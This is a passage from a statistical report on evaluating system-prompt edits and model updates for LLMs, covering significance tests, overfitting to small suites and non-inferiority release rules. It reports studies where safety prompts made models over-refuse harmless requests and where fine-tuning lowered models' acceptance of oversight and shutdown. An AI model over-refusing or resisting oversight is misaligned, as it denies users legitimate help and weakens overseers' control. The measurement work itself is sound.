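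These totals don't give the number of fixes and breaks, but they limit the possible p-values. Qwen failed only four source-based cases at baseline, so condition C fixed at most four and broke at most 21. Even with that split, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0009. For Llama, the split with the lowest p-value is three fixes and no breaks, which gives p = 0.25. The fall for Qwen is therefore well supported, but the rise for Llama could easily be chance.

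The difference between the models is also well supported. The rules lowered Qwen's pass rate by 57 points and raised Llama's by 10, so their effects differed by 67 points. That difference is more than two standard errors from zero for any combination of newly passing and newly failing tests consistent with the totals.

The results are less clear for condition D, which lowered Qwen's source-based score from 26 to 16 and Llama's from 19 to 16. Qwen's drop is significant (p ≤ 0.031) and Llama's isn't. But the two effects differ by 23 points, with a standard error between 10 and 21 points if the effects are independent, so the totals aren't enough to tell whether the models responded differently.

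Across the three suites, Commey's results allow 24 comparisons with the baseline. Seven are significant regardless of how the results are paired: D and E on extraction for Llama, C, D and E on extraction for Qwen, and C and D on the source-based suite for Qwen. The other 17, including every change on the instruction suite, can't reach the 5% level on the exact test. Six of the seven would also survive a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests, but condition D on Qwen's source-based suite might not.

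Commey generated part of each suite from templates, so the cases are not fully independent and the true p-values are probably higher. The largest effects should remain significant. Commey uses the experiment to show that prompt changes need testing and does not claim general rules for writing prompts. The experiment compares two unrelated models, which may differ more than successive versions of one model.

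### Whether safety prompts carry over to a new version

Few studies have directly tested a safety prompt tuned for one model version on its successor. The closest evidence suggests that a prompt's effect on the overall tendency to refuse carries over better than its other effects. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that all 13 of their models had a stronger tendency to refuse when the prompt prioritized refusing unsafe requests than when it prioritized answering. But the effects on how well the models distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones were small and varied in direction from model to model.

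Even when a safety prompt shifts two models' behavior in the same direction, the size of the effect can differ a great deal. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a safety prompt brought Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for harmless image questions to 43.7% on one test, while VisionReasoner's rate changed little. If a prompt tells the model to refuse when unsure, a team can reasonably expect it to increase refusals on the next version, but can't predict how many legitimate users the model will turn away.

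In Guo's study, replacing Claude Code's long system prompt with a single line lowered the share of papers that Opus 4.6 accepted from 82% to 57%, but left all 24 ratings by Opus 5.5 unchanged. The drop for Opus 4.6 is only about five papers, so its statistical significance is borderline at best on the exact test. The result still illustrates how an edit can affect one version but not a later one, which supports Anthropic's plan to test changes to that prompt on each model.

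Model versions can also differ in how literally they follow instructions. *Prompt Migration* (2025), an account of moving a search application to newer models, quotes OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide, which warned that prompts written for other models might not work immediately because GPT-4.1 followed instructions more closely and inferred fewer unstated rules. A safety prompt that relies on the model to fill in obvious exceptions could therefore cause more over-refusals after such an upgrade.

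Studies of other tasks give mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved optimized prompts between models in 49 combinations, of which 31 improved, 16 got worse and two stayed the same. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) did the same with 11 models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. Individual answers matched the recipient model's baseline 90.4% of the time. At that rate, about five answers would change in a suite of 50 items, but the score would hardly change. According to *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), earlier research found that the best prompt templates don't transfer reliably even within one family of models.

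### An instrument for detecting drift

Kaplan keeps the questions fixed and tests whether the model has changed. He measures "disposition", meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown or declining unnecessary power. The test has 30 questions on self-interest and 30 on accepting oversight, each worded six ways, plus 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate model classifies each reply as aligned or not. Kaplan pairs the answers item by item and computes intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single wordings.

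To check for false alarms, Kaplan sampled every model configuration twice and compared the two samples. The 95% interval for the difference in self-interest excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance.

The study also includes positive controls, which are changes that the instrument ought to detect. Kaplan trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The table shows the resulting change in aligned answers on self-interest for one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, relative to training on correct advice only:

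| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

The model trained on 75% harmful data looked normal with reasoning on, but the same weights gave far fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. A team that shortens or disables reasoning to save money therefore needs a new baseline, even if the model's name and weights are unchanged.

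When the instrument detects no drift, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. The bound was ±3 points for the 75% model with reasoning on and wider than ±5 points in some other comparisons.

Precision depended heavily on the number of questions. In comparisons with little or no drift, the minimum detectable effect was 2.5 to 11 points on the self-interest and oversight questions. On the 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, similar to an ordinary safety suite. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability on the self-interest questions, so adding questions would have helped more than improving the classifier.

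A combined score can hide this kind of drift. In a preliminary run, the average score over seven dispositions fell by a non-significant 2.6 points, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new questions about self-interest and found a drop of 12 points, so selection probably inflated the first estimate.

Training on correct medical advice also weakened refusals. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 19. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they are a reason to retest a model on harmful requests even after an update unrelated to safety.

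The study did not test closed models or real provider updates, and Kaplan chose the equivalence bounds after collecting the data. A team can still use the method by running a prompt against itself as the null comparison and deleting an important refusal rule as a positive control. If the suite shows no effect from the deletion on the new model, either the rule no longer affects the model's behavior or the suite can't detect the effect.

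## Overfitting a prompt to its suite

The tests described so far assume that a team compares one edit with the old prompt, but most teams keep the same suite for months and run it after every edit. The score can then rise without any improvement on new requests if the team tries several prompts and keeps the top scorer, tests so many edits that one passes by chance, or writes each edit in response to earlier results. The last practice can lead to adaptive overfitting, where gains on the suite don't carry over to new items.

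### Choosing the best of several prompts

Suppose a team tries ten prompts that all have a true pass rate of 80%. On 50 items, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the center, so the top prompt's score is about 8.7 points too high (8.3 by an exact binomial calculation). Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The eight-point gain in the 50-item example is about what the best of ten equally good prompts would show.

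Scores on the same items usually have correlated errors. An easy suite raises all ten scores, which doesn't help any prompt to win, so a correlation of ρ multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ):

| Prompts tried | Bias, independent errors | Bias, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 20 | 10.6 points | 7.5 points |

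Trying five prompts instead of ten lowers the bias by only about a quarter, while using four times as many items halves it.

Keeping the top scorer is still sensible, because it is probably better than the average candidate. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), choosing among five automatically written variants on validation data worked better than accepting each new prompt unchecked (p = 0.0014), while checking a single variant made no significant difference (p = 0.44). But it is a mistake to use the score that picked the winner as an estimate of how good the winner is.

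### Testing many edits

If 20 edits have no effect and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In a two-sided test, only half of these favor the new prompt, so the chance of at least one false improvement is about 40%. At the average false alarm rate of 2.1% that Fagerland and colleagues found for the exact McNemar test, the two figures fall to 35% and 19%. Tests on the same items are not independent, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false alarm but makes several at once more likely.

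The Bonferroni correction, which an earlier section applied to two planned subgroups, would require a p-value of at most 0.0025 for each of 20 edits. An edit would need at least ten fixes to reach that, even with no breaks. The old prompt in the example fails only nine items, so no edit could pass. The count of edits must also include those the team tested and abandoned, which few teams record.

### Writing edits in response to results

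Corrections for the number of tests assume that the suite's results did not influence what the team chose to test. This assumption fails once the team builds on earlier results.

Suppose each edit fixes two items and breaks two on average, and the true pass rate stays at 80%. If the team tries ten such edits separately on the original prompt and keeps the best, the score rises by about six points. If the team instead keeps every edit that raises the score and builds on it, lucky changes accumulate, and by a rough calculation the score rises by about nine points after ten rounds.

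Real edits target particular failures, so they can fit the suite much faster. A team could read the nine failures in the example, add a clause for each and reach 50 out of 50. If each clause fixed only half of the similar failures outside the suite, a true pass rate of 82% would rise to 91%. That is a gain of 9 percentage points, half the 18-point gain measured on the suite.

Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, derive a limit on this bias. When a team picks the best of M fixed prompts on n items, the expected bias is at most

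√( ln M / 2n )

and some sets of prompts come close to the limit. For ten prompts and 50 items, it is 15 points. Over several rounds of editing, the logarithms add up, so ten rounds with a choice of two edits each count as 2¹⁰, or 1,024, prompts. The limit is then 26 points, although the team has made only ten decisions.

### Suites built from past failures

As an earlier section noted, some items in a suite built from past failures failed by chance and will pass on a rerun of the same prompt. If pᵢ is the probability that item i passes on a given trial, the share of failed items that will pass on a rerun is

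average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / average of (1 − pᵢ)

The share of failures that would pass on a rerun is the prompt's prediction variance divided by its failure rate. With the variances assumed earlier for the 50-item example, this is 0.06 / 0.18, or one third. If the full suite were rerun, about three of the nine failed items would pass and about three of the 41 passed items would fail, so the score would hardly change.

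A suite of 50 past failures has no recorded passes that an edit could break. About 17 of the 50 would pass if the team reran the unchanged prompt. If the team records the baseline as 0 out of 50, an edit that does nothing will appear to fix about 17 items and break none, with a p-value of 0.00002. The same thing happens when a team edits the prompt and reruns only the items that failed.

Rerunning the old prompt on the collected items corrects for failures that happened by chance, but the suite is still biased against the old prompt. Suppose two prompts each pass 80% of all requests, each prompt's result on a given request never changes, and the two disagree on 16% of requests, half in each direction. The new prompt then passes 40% of the requests that the old one fails. On a suite made of the old prompt's failures, the old prompt would score 0% and the new one 40%, although they are equally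 good. A fair comparison needs items collected without regard to how the old prompt handled them.

### A 24-example development set

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) shows how little a small development set reveals about competing prompts. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents (a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert) debated whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, and fixed rules combined their verdicts. A language model rewrote the agents' prompts based on the system's failures, using 24 development examples and 30 more for selection. Ji then tested the original prompts and seven alternatives on 120 held-out items, 20 from each of six datasets.

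| Prompts | Development set (24) | Held-out set (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| Rewrite starting with the skeptic | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| Rewrite starting with the domain expert | 66.7% | 50.8% |

The two rewrites each scored 16 out of 24 on the development items, one more than the original prompt. On the held-out items, their scores differed by 8.3 points, with one above the original and the other below it.

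The skeptic-first rewrite got right every held-out item that any of the seven alternatives got right. It therefore differs from the expert-first rewrite on only ten items, all in its favor, which gives a p-value of 0.002. Correcting for all 21 possible pairs of alternatives raises this to 0.04, so the difference is probably real. If two prompts differ in one direction on 8.3% of items, a set of 24 items will show no difference about one time in eight and a significant difference about one time in 100.

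The evidence that the best rewrite beat the original is weaker. The rewrite fixed seven items and broke none (p = 0.016), but a Bonferroni correction for seven alternatives raises the p-value to 0.11. Repeated runs of the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points. On another 120 items, the rewrite gained 5.0 points (p = 0.031). If Ji planned that test for this rewrite alone, it needs no correction and is the better evidence. Ji still calls the result exploratory.

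### A research agent tuned on 24 tasks

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer et al., 2026) tested the same kind of method on a larger scale. The agent searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Each task's score runs from 0 to 1 depending on citation quality, but a wrong answer scores 0. GEPA, an optimizer in which a language model reads records of past runs and rewrites the prompt, used 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks. The test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other two sets.

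GEPA wrote six new versions of the prompt, and the best raised the average validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks, the same version raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The test gain was statistically significant, but the validation gain was 2.6 times as large. Two further runs of GEPA also produced significant test gains, of 0.130 and 0.112, and the validation gain was larger than the test gain each time.

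Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy grader. They also checked for memorization, since nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. On those same 24 training questions, the prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics, so the memorized answers had added almost nothing. The spread of the test results supports selection as the explanation. On 24 tasks, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 0.065, so the best-scoring of six equally good versions would appear about 0.08 better than it is.

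The prompt also contained useful general rules, such as attaching one claim to each citation. When Lumer and colleagues removed the memorized answers and kept the rules, the shorter prompt achieved 57% of the gain on 100 test tasks. With so few tasks, the shorter prompt was neither significantly better than the original nor significantly worse than the full prompt. A team can still remove clauses that mention specific test items, since those clauses lengthen the prompt and probably do little for new requests.

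### Other automatic optimizers

Overfitting is easier to see with automatic optimizers, which make many more choices based on a suite than most people would. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, optimized prompts for five benchmarks in law, general knowledge, mathematics, privacy and instruction following. Most validation sets had 14 to 32 items. Across 17 edited prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. Gains on individual benchmarks were less predictable. On a legal task, one prompt gained 12 points on 25 validation items but lost two points on 49 test items, fixing eight and breaking nine. In a separate check, letting the optimizer read the test items raised accuracy on them from 73.4% to 95.3%.

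*MAGE* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Prompts that GEPA tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how much of a validation gain could be due to chance. To simulate a candidate no better than the original prompt, they took the differences between the selected and original prompts' scores on each item, centered them on zero and randomly reversed their signs. They drew as many simulated candidates as the optimizer had tried, kept the best, and repeated the process 20,000 times. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. SkillOpt is an optimizer that edits a separate document of instructions.

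| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Candidates | Validation gain | Median by chance | 95th percentile by chance | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |

Two of the runs had the same validation gain of 6.0 points. SkillOpt's gain came from the best of 20 candidates on 50 items and disappeared on new problems. GEPA's gain came from the best of three candidates on 100 items. It was larger than chance would usually produce, and it carried over to new problems.

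A large validation gain still doesn't guarantee a gain on held-out tasks. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt's score on HotpotQA rose by 15.6 points on the selection set but fell by 3.2 on 500 held-out tasks. The starting score was 0.62 on the selection set, while the model's baseline on the held-out tasks was 0.82, so the two measurements probably differed in some other way and not only by chance.

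### Controlling what a test set reveals

Limiting what each use reveals is one way to reuse a test set safely. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which lets analysts query a held-out set through a program. The program returns only the training result if it roughly agrees with the held-out result, and otherwise returns the held-out result with random noise added. This way, the analyst learns little about individual held-out items.

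Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder, published the same year, for competition leaderboards. It releases a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, so competitors can't learn from small fluctuations.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) describes REUSE, a stricter method for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. REUSE returns only which candidate, if any, replaces the current version (a "promotion"). The program or person writing the candidates never sees scores or item results from the test set, but can use a separate development set freely.

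With this restriction, the test set can influence later candidates only through the record of past decisions. If each round tests K candidates and p of the first t − 1 rounds ended in a promotion, there are C(t − 1, p) Kᵖ possible records. Each record leads to candidates that don't otherwise depend on the test set, so an ordinary paired test is valid for each. REUSE divides a total error budget α among all the comparisons that could arise. A candidate in round t after p promotions gets

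δ = α / [ t(t + 1) (p + 1)(p + 2) C(t − 1, p) Kᵖ⁺¹ ]

By default, half of δ goes to a one-sided exact test of fixes against breaks, and the other half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on forest cover classification. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a machine learning program in each of 200 rounds. They ran this 30 times with test sets of 2,000 items and 30 times with test sets of 10,000, and checked every promotion on 50,000 further examples.

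| Rule for promotion | False promotions, 2,000 items | Final gain | False promotions, 10,000 items | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 75 of 390 | 7.0 points | 71 | 7.2 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.5 points | 3 | 7.2 points |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.4 points | 0 | 6.9 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.0 points | 0 | 7.2 points |

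REUSE made no false promotions and matched the final gain of the rule that took the highest score. But an ordinary 5% test on each candidate had already removed most of the false promotions. REUSE also depended on a development set of 20,000 examples to screen out weak candidates before they reached the test. A variant that used the test set in every round made only one promotion per run with 2,000 test items.

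### Applying REUSE to a small suite

With one candidate per round and a 5% error budget, a candidate that breaks nothing needs the following number of fixes:

| Round | Earlier promotions | Fixes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 18 |

In round one, δ is 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and the test gets half of that, 0.00625. Seven fixes give a one-sided p-value of 1/128 (about 0.0078), which is too high, but eight give 1/256 (about 0.0039), which is low enough. If the team doesn't need the lower bound and gives the test all of δ, a first promotion takes seven fixes in round one and 13 in round ten.

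The old prompt in the 50-item example fails nine items. To pass in round one, an edit would have to fix at least eight of them and break no others. From round three onward, no edit could pass. The edit in the example fixes six items and breaks two, which is well short of the round-one requirement.

Sun and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the smallest gain that REUSE detects reliably, √(2ψ ln(2/δ)/n), where ψ is the share of discordant items. With 16% discordant, this gain in round one is 1.3 points on 10,000 items and 2.8 points on 2,000. On 50 items it is 18 points, which is impossible when only 16% of items change. With a small suite, REUSE would prevent false promotions mainly by preventing almost all promotions.

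### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Machine learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, often with less overfitting than theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the evidence. When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all models scored lower, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little serious overfitting.

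Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies can be described in a few words, too few to hold much information about the quirks of a test set. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks while seeing only validation scores. A second agent received a description of at most 32 tokens, along with the training data, and had to reproduce the result. It matched the first agent, within a 5% margin, at 38 of 41 points of progress. In another experiment, agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores.

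In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose the best of 30 settings using either a validation set or, against the usual rule, the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated scores, but the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

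People who edit prompts by hand also choose among few versions. Lee and Kahng's participants saved about four each. On a 50-item suite, the best of four equally good prompts would score about six points above its true score, or about four points if the prompts' errors correlate at 0.5.

This evidence is a good reason not to dismiss every reused suite, but it applies poorly to small ones. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 items. Fregonara and colleagues found average inflation ranging from about half the variation between runs to slightly more than all of it. If the same ratio held for a 50-item suite with a standard error of 5.7 points, scores would be roughly three to six points too high.

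Prompt editors also usually read the items that fail, whereas Bertran and colleagues' agents saw only scores. When the agents could instead read the validation data and were told to maximize the validation score at all costs, their results were more than 10% better on validation data than on new data at 38 of 102 points. Few teams are that aggressive, but reading failures and writing clauses for them can overfit the prompt to the suite in the same way.

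### A description-length bound for 50 items

The argument from short descriptions has a precise form. Suppose the suite can lead the team to at most M different prompts, and each is fixed before anyone sees the suite. With probability 1 − δ, where δ is now simply the accepted risk of error, the measured and true pass rates of all M prompts differ by at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

The shorter the description of a prompt, the fewer prompts are possible and the tighter the bound. At 95% confidence, it gives:

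| What the suite can determine | Possible prompts | Bound, 50 items | Bound, 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as the prompt is fixed in advance | 1 | 19 points | 1.9 points |
| A choice among ten prompts | 10 | 24 points | 2.4 points |
| Ten yes-or-no decisions | 1,024 | 33 points | 3.3 points |
| Up to 32 tokens of new text | about 10¹⁶⁰ | no limit | 19 points |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. For 50 items, the formula gives a bound of 193 points, which is uninformative because a pass rate can't be wrong by more than 100. Counting every possible sequence makes the bound too pessimistic, since nearly all sequences of 32 tokens are nonsense. Bertran and colleagues suggest weighting messages by their probability under a language model. If the text carried three bits per token, an illustrative figure, the bound for 50 items would still be about 84 points.

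Tighter versions of the bound exist, but they can't make up for the lack of data. On 50 items, even a prompt written without using the suite has a score with a wide confidence interval. The improvement from a short edit may well carry over to new requests, but a team with 50 items can't prove that from the edit's length.

### Held-out items, fresh items and limits on feedback

A held-out set removes the bias from the final score if nobody uses it to write the prompt, choose between versions or decide when to stop editing. The team can still read failures and try as many versions as it likes on the development items. The held-out score becomes biased again once a disappointing result leads the team to edit the prompt and retest it on the same items. All paraphrases of a request must also go in the same set, either development or held-out. Lumer and colleagues ensured this by keeping the topics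 in the two sets separate.

Holding out half of a 50-item suite makes the final estimate unbiased but imprecise. With only 25 items on each side, the team chooses its edits using noisier results, and the final comparison has even less power than the 17% calculated for 50 items.

Fresh items, collected after the team finishes the prompt, give the same protection and can't have influenced any edit. They also reflect what users currently ask. Each test needs new labels, but the team can add the used items to the development set. The team should run both prompts on the fresh items, since these may be easier or harder than the old ones.

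Testing fewer prompt versions on the suite reduces selection bias and false alarms without new labels, but the benefit is limited. On 50 items, going from 20 versions to five lowers the bias from 10.6 to 6.6 points. Several small edits can be tested together as one version, but the result doesn't show which edits helped.

The evidence on coarser feedback is mixed. A yes-or-no signal was enough for Bertran and colleagues' agents. But when Lumer and colleagues gave their optimizer one overall score instead of separate comments on each aspect of the citations, the average gain on 120 held-out tasks fell from +0.075 to −0.021. They ran each version only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The two results are compatible because Bertran and colleagues' agents could still study the training data in full, while Lumer and colleagues' optimizer no longer received the explanations it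 used to diagnose failures. A team can therefore read every reply on its development items and learn only the final decision from its held-out set.

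## Setting a release rule and spending the test budget

A held-out set gives a team an unbiased measurement, but the team still needs a rule to turn that measurement into a decision. Any rule will sometimes block an acceptable prompt and sometimes let through an unacceptable one. Before running any tests, the team can calculate how often each error will happen.

### Error rates of common rules

A common rule for regression suites is to block the release if any item fails. Suppose a team would accept a true failure rate of 1% but not one of 5%. With 50 items, a prompt that fails 1% of the time has at least one failure in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of tests, so the team would often block a prompt it considers acceptable. A prompt that fails 5% of the time passes all 50 items in 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of tests. Allowing a few failures reduces the first error and increases the second:

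| Failures allowed in 50 items | Chance of blocking a 1% failure rate | Chance of releasing a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 8% |
| 1 | 9% | 28% |
| 2 | 1% | 54% |

With 105 items and two failures allowed, both errors fall below 10%. Adding items without allowing more failures only makes the rule stricter. A team that tests 200 items and blocks on any failure would reject the prompt with a 1% failure rate 87% of the time.

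Factories have used such calculations for decades to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, recommends them for military testing and advises setting two limits, a failure rate that should pass and a higher one that should not. In one of Truett's examples, a system should pass if it fails 10% of the time and be rejected if it fails 20%. With 50 tests and six failures allowed, the risk of rejecting the good system is 23% and the risk of accepting the bad one is 10%. With seven allowed, the risks are 12% and 19%. If a team sets only one limit, the two risks for a system exactly at that limit add up to 100%, so reducing one raises the other.

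Fixed thresholds on several scores have the same weakness. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that promotes a build only if it meets the thresholds for all five quality measures, rejects it after a severe shortfall and otherwise holds it for review. Suppose each measure were a pass rate on its own set of 50 items, with the threshold and the true rate both at 90%. The build would meet each threshold 62% of the time but all five only 9% of the time.

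Other rules compare the new prompt with the old one. The table gives the chance that a team ships an edit under each of four rules, for a 50-item suite in which 16% of items change. The last row uses a normal approximation.

| Ship if | True loss of 8 points | True loss of 4 points | No true change | True gain of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score did not fall | 10% | 30% | 57% | 95% |
| The score is not significantly worse | 83% | 95% | 99% | almost 100% |
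| The score is significantly better | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 17% |
| The data rule out a loss of 5 points | 1% | 7% | 22% | 76% |

Shipping an edit whenever the score does not fall is a reasonable way to choose between prompts when mistakes do little harm. But this rule lets through three in ten edits that make the prompt four points worse, and a team that makes many edits will ship several of them. Requiring a significant improvement prevents nearly all harmful releases but also rejects five in six edits that make the prompt eight points better. Blocking only significant losses is the worst rule for safety, because a smaller or noisier test makes a harmful edit easier to ship.

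### Non-inferiority testing

The last rule in the table is a non-inferiority test. The team chooses a margin m, the largest loss it would accept, and takes as its null hypothesis that the new prompt is worse by at least m. It ships only if the data reject that hypothesis, so the burden of proof is on the edit. With D as the measured change and ψ as the share of discordant items, the edit passes at the 5% level if

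D − 1.645 √( (ψ − D²) / n ) > −m

Suppose an edit fixes three of the 50 items and breaks three. The score is unchanged and the McNemar p-value is 1. That doesn't prove the edit is harmless, though many teams would think it does. ψ is 12%, so the left side is −8.1 points, and the data can't rule out a true loss of five points, or even one of about eight.

Even identical results on all 50 items would not be quite enough. An edit that breaks 5% of requests and fixes none leaves all 50 unchanged 8% of the time, which is above the 5% level. The team would need 59 unchanged items to exclude a five-point loss. (The formula above fails in this case, because it gives an interval with zero width.)

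*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) uses simulations to show how failing to detect harm differs from ruling it out. The simulated test suites had up to 32 slices, or categories of test cases, with 512 cases each. In one slice, the new model's true loss was 2.2 points, just over the tolerated 2.0. A rule that blocked only detected harm released this model in 92.7% of trials with one slice and 99.7% with 32. The rate rose because correcting for multiple tests made harm harder to detect. An exact non-inferiority test released the model in 2.9% and 2.6% of trials, respectively.

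A related method, equivalence testing, checks that the change is smaller than the margin in both directions. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance. Equal scores are weak evidence for such claims. The two models got different items right in 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores in Singh's collection of public results.

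Singh gives a formula for the number of items needed, which for 80% power is

n = 6.18 ψ / m²

if the true change is zero. This is correct for a non-inferiority test. Singh uses it for equivalence, where both directions have to pass, and there it gives a power of only 60%. The factor for 80% power is 8.56. With 16% of items discordant and a five-point margin, a team needs about 396 items to show non-inferiority and 548 to show equivalence. A team deciding whether to ship rarely needs equivalence, since it has no reason to block an edit for being too good.

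### Margins for harmful compliance and over-refusal

Harmful compliance and over-refusal need separate margins for the same reason they need separate pass rates. A team should choose both margins before it sees the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make automated decisions, recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. Its default margin of two points was based on the size of change that a 2,000-item test could detect. Setting the margin this way for a small suite would be a mistake, because 50 items can detect only large changes and the margin would be far too large.

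A better way to set the margins is to weigh how often each kind of error would occur and how bad it would be. Suppose 1% of real requests are harmful, and the team considers one harmful reply as bad as 250 wrongful refusals. A one-point rise in harmful compliance is then about as bad as a 2.5-point rise in over-refusal (0.01 × 250 / 0.99), so a two-point margin for harmful compliance is roughly equivalent to a five-point margin for over-refusal.

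If the prompt must pass both tests, each can use the full 5% level, without a Bonferroni or Holm correction. A prompt that exceeds either margin can be shipped only if it passes the test for that margin by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any number of slices. But extra tests reduce power. If a good prompt has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, its chance of passing both is 64%.

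The required number of items also depends on what the edit does. For a true change of δ, the test needs roughly 6.18 ψ / (m + δ)² items. With 10% of items discordant and no true change, a five-point margin requires about 250 harmless requests. A two-point margin on harmful requests would require about 1,550 under the same conditions. But if the edit improves refusals by ten points, with 12% of items discordant, about 50 harmful requests are enough for that two-point margin. Non-inferiority is therefore much easier to show on the error that the edit is meant to reduce.

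A new version often can't pass a strict test when the suite is small. Zhang and colleagues tried their method on models that recognize handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test cases per digit and a three-point margin. The method kept the old model in every run, including runs where the new one was slightly more accurate on average.

Margins can also add up. A team that accepts a loss of up to two points at each of five releases could lose ten points without breaking its own rule. It can prevent this by periodically comparing the current prompt with a fixed earlier version, running both on the current model.

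### Decisions based on expected cost

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) notes that people often use non-inferiority tests when a new model has other advantages, such as lower cost or simplicity. When an edit's main effect is to trade one error for another, a team can compare the costs directly. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, G the gain in correct refusals and R the rise in over-refusal. The edit lowers the expected cost if

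h × G × (cost of a harmful reply) > (1 − h) × R × (cost of a wrongful refusal)

In the 50-item example, G is 20 points and R is 10. Under the assumptions above, 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. The new prompt would prevent 20 harmful replies, which are together as bad as 5,000 wrongful refusals, but it would also wrongly refuse 990 more harmless requests. The expected benefit is large, and the new prompt would break even if a harmful reply were only about 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

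This calculation does not use the p-value of 0.29. Keeping the old prompt also carries an expected loss, so if both prompts are equally easy to run, the one with the lower expected loss is the better choice even when the evidence is weak. Significance tests guard against replacing the old prompt by mistake, which is valuable only if such mistakes are worse than missed improvements.

The gain in refusals could be as small as 6 points and the rise in over-refusal as large as 26, according to one-sided 95% limits from Newcombe's method. If both were true, the new prompt would do more harm than the old one, equivalent to 1,074 additional wrongful refusals. The team should also estimate these changes on held-out items. If people can't agree on how much weight to give a harmful reply, or if a single one would be disastrous, a fixed limit is easier to defend than an average.

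### Wald's sequential test

A team doesn't always have to run a fixed number of items. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), updates a running total after each result and stops when the evidence is strong enough.

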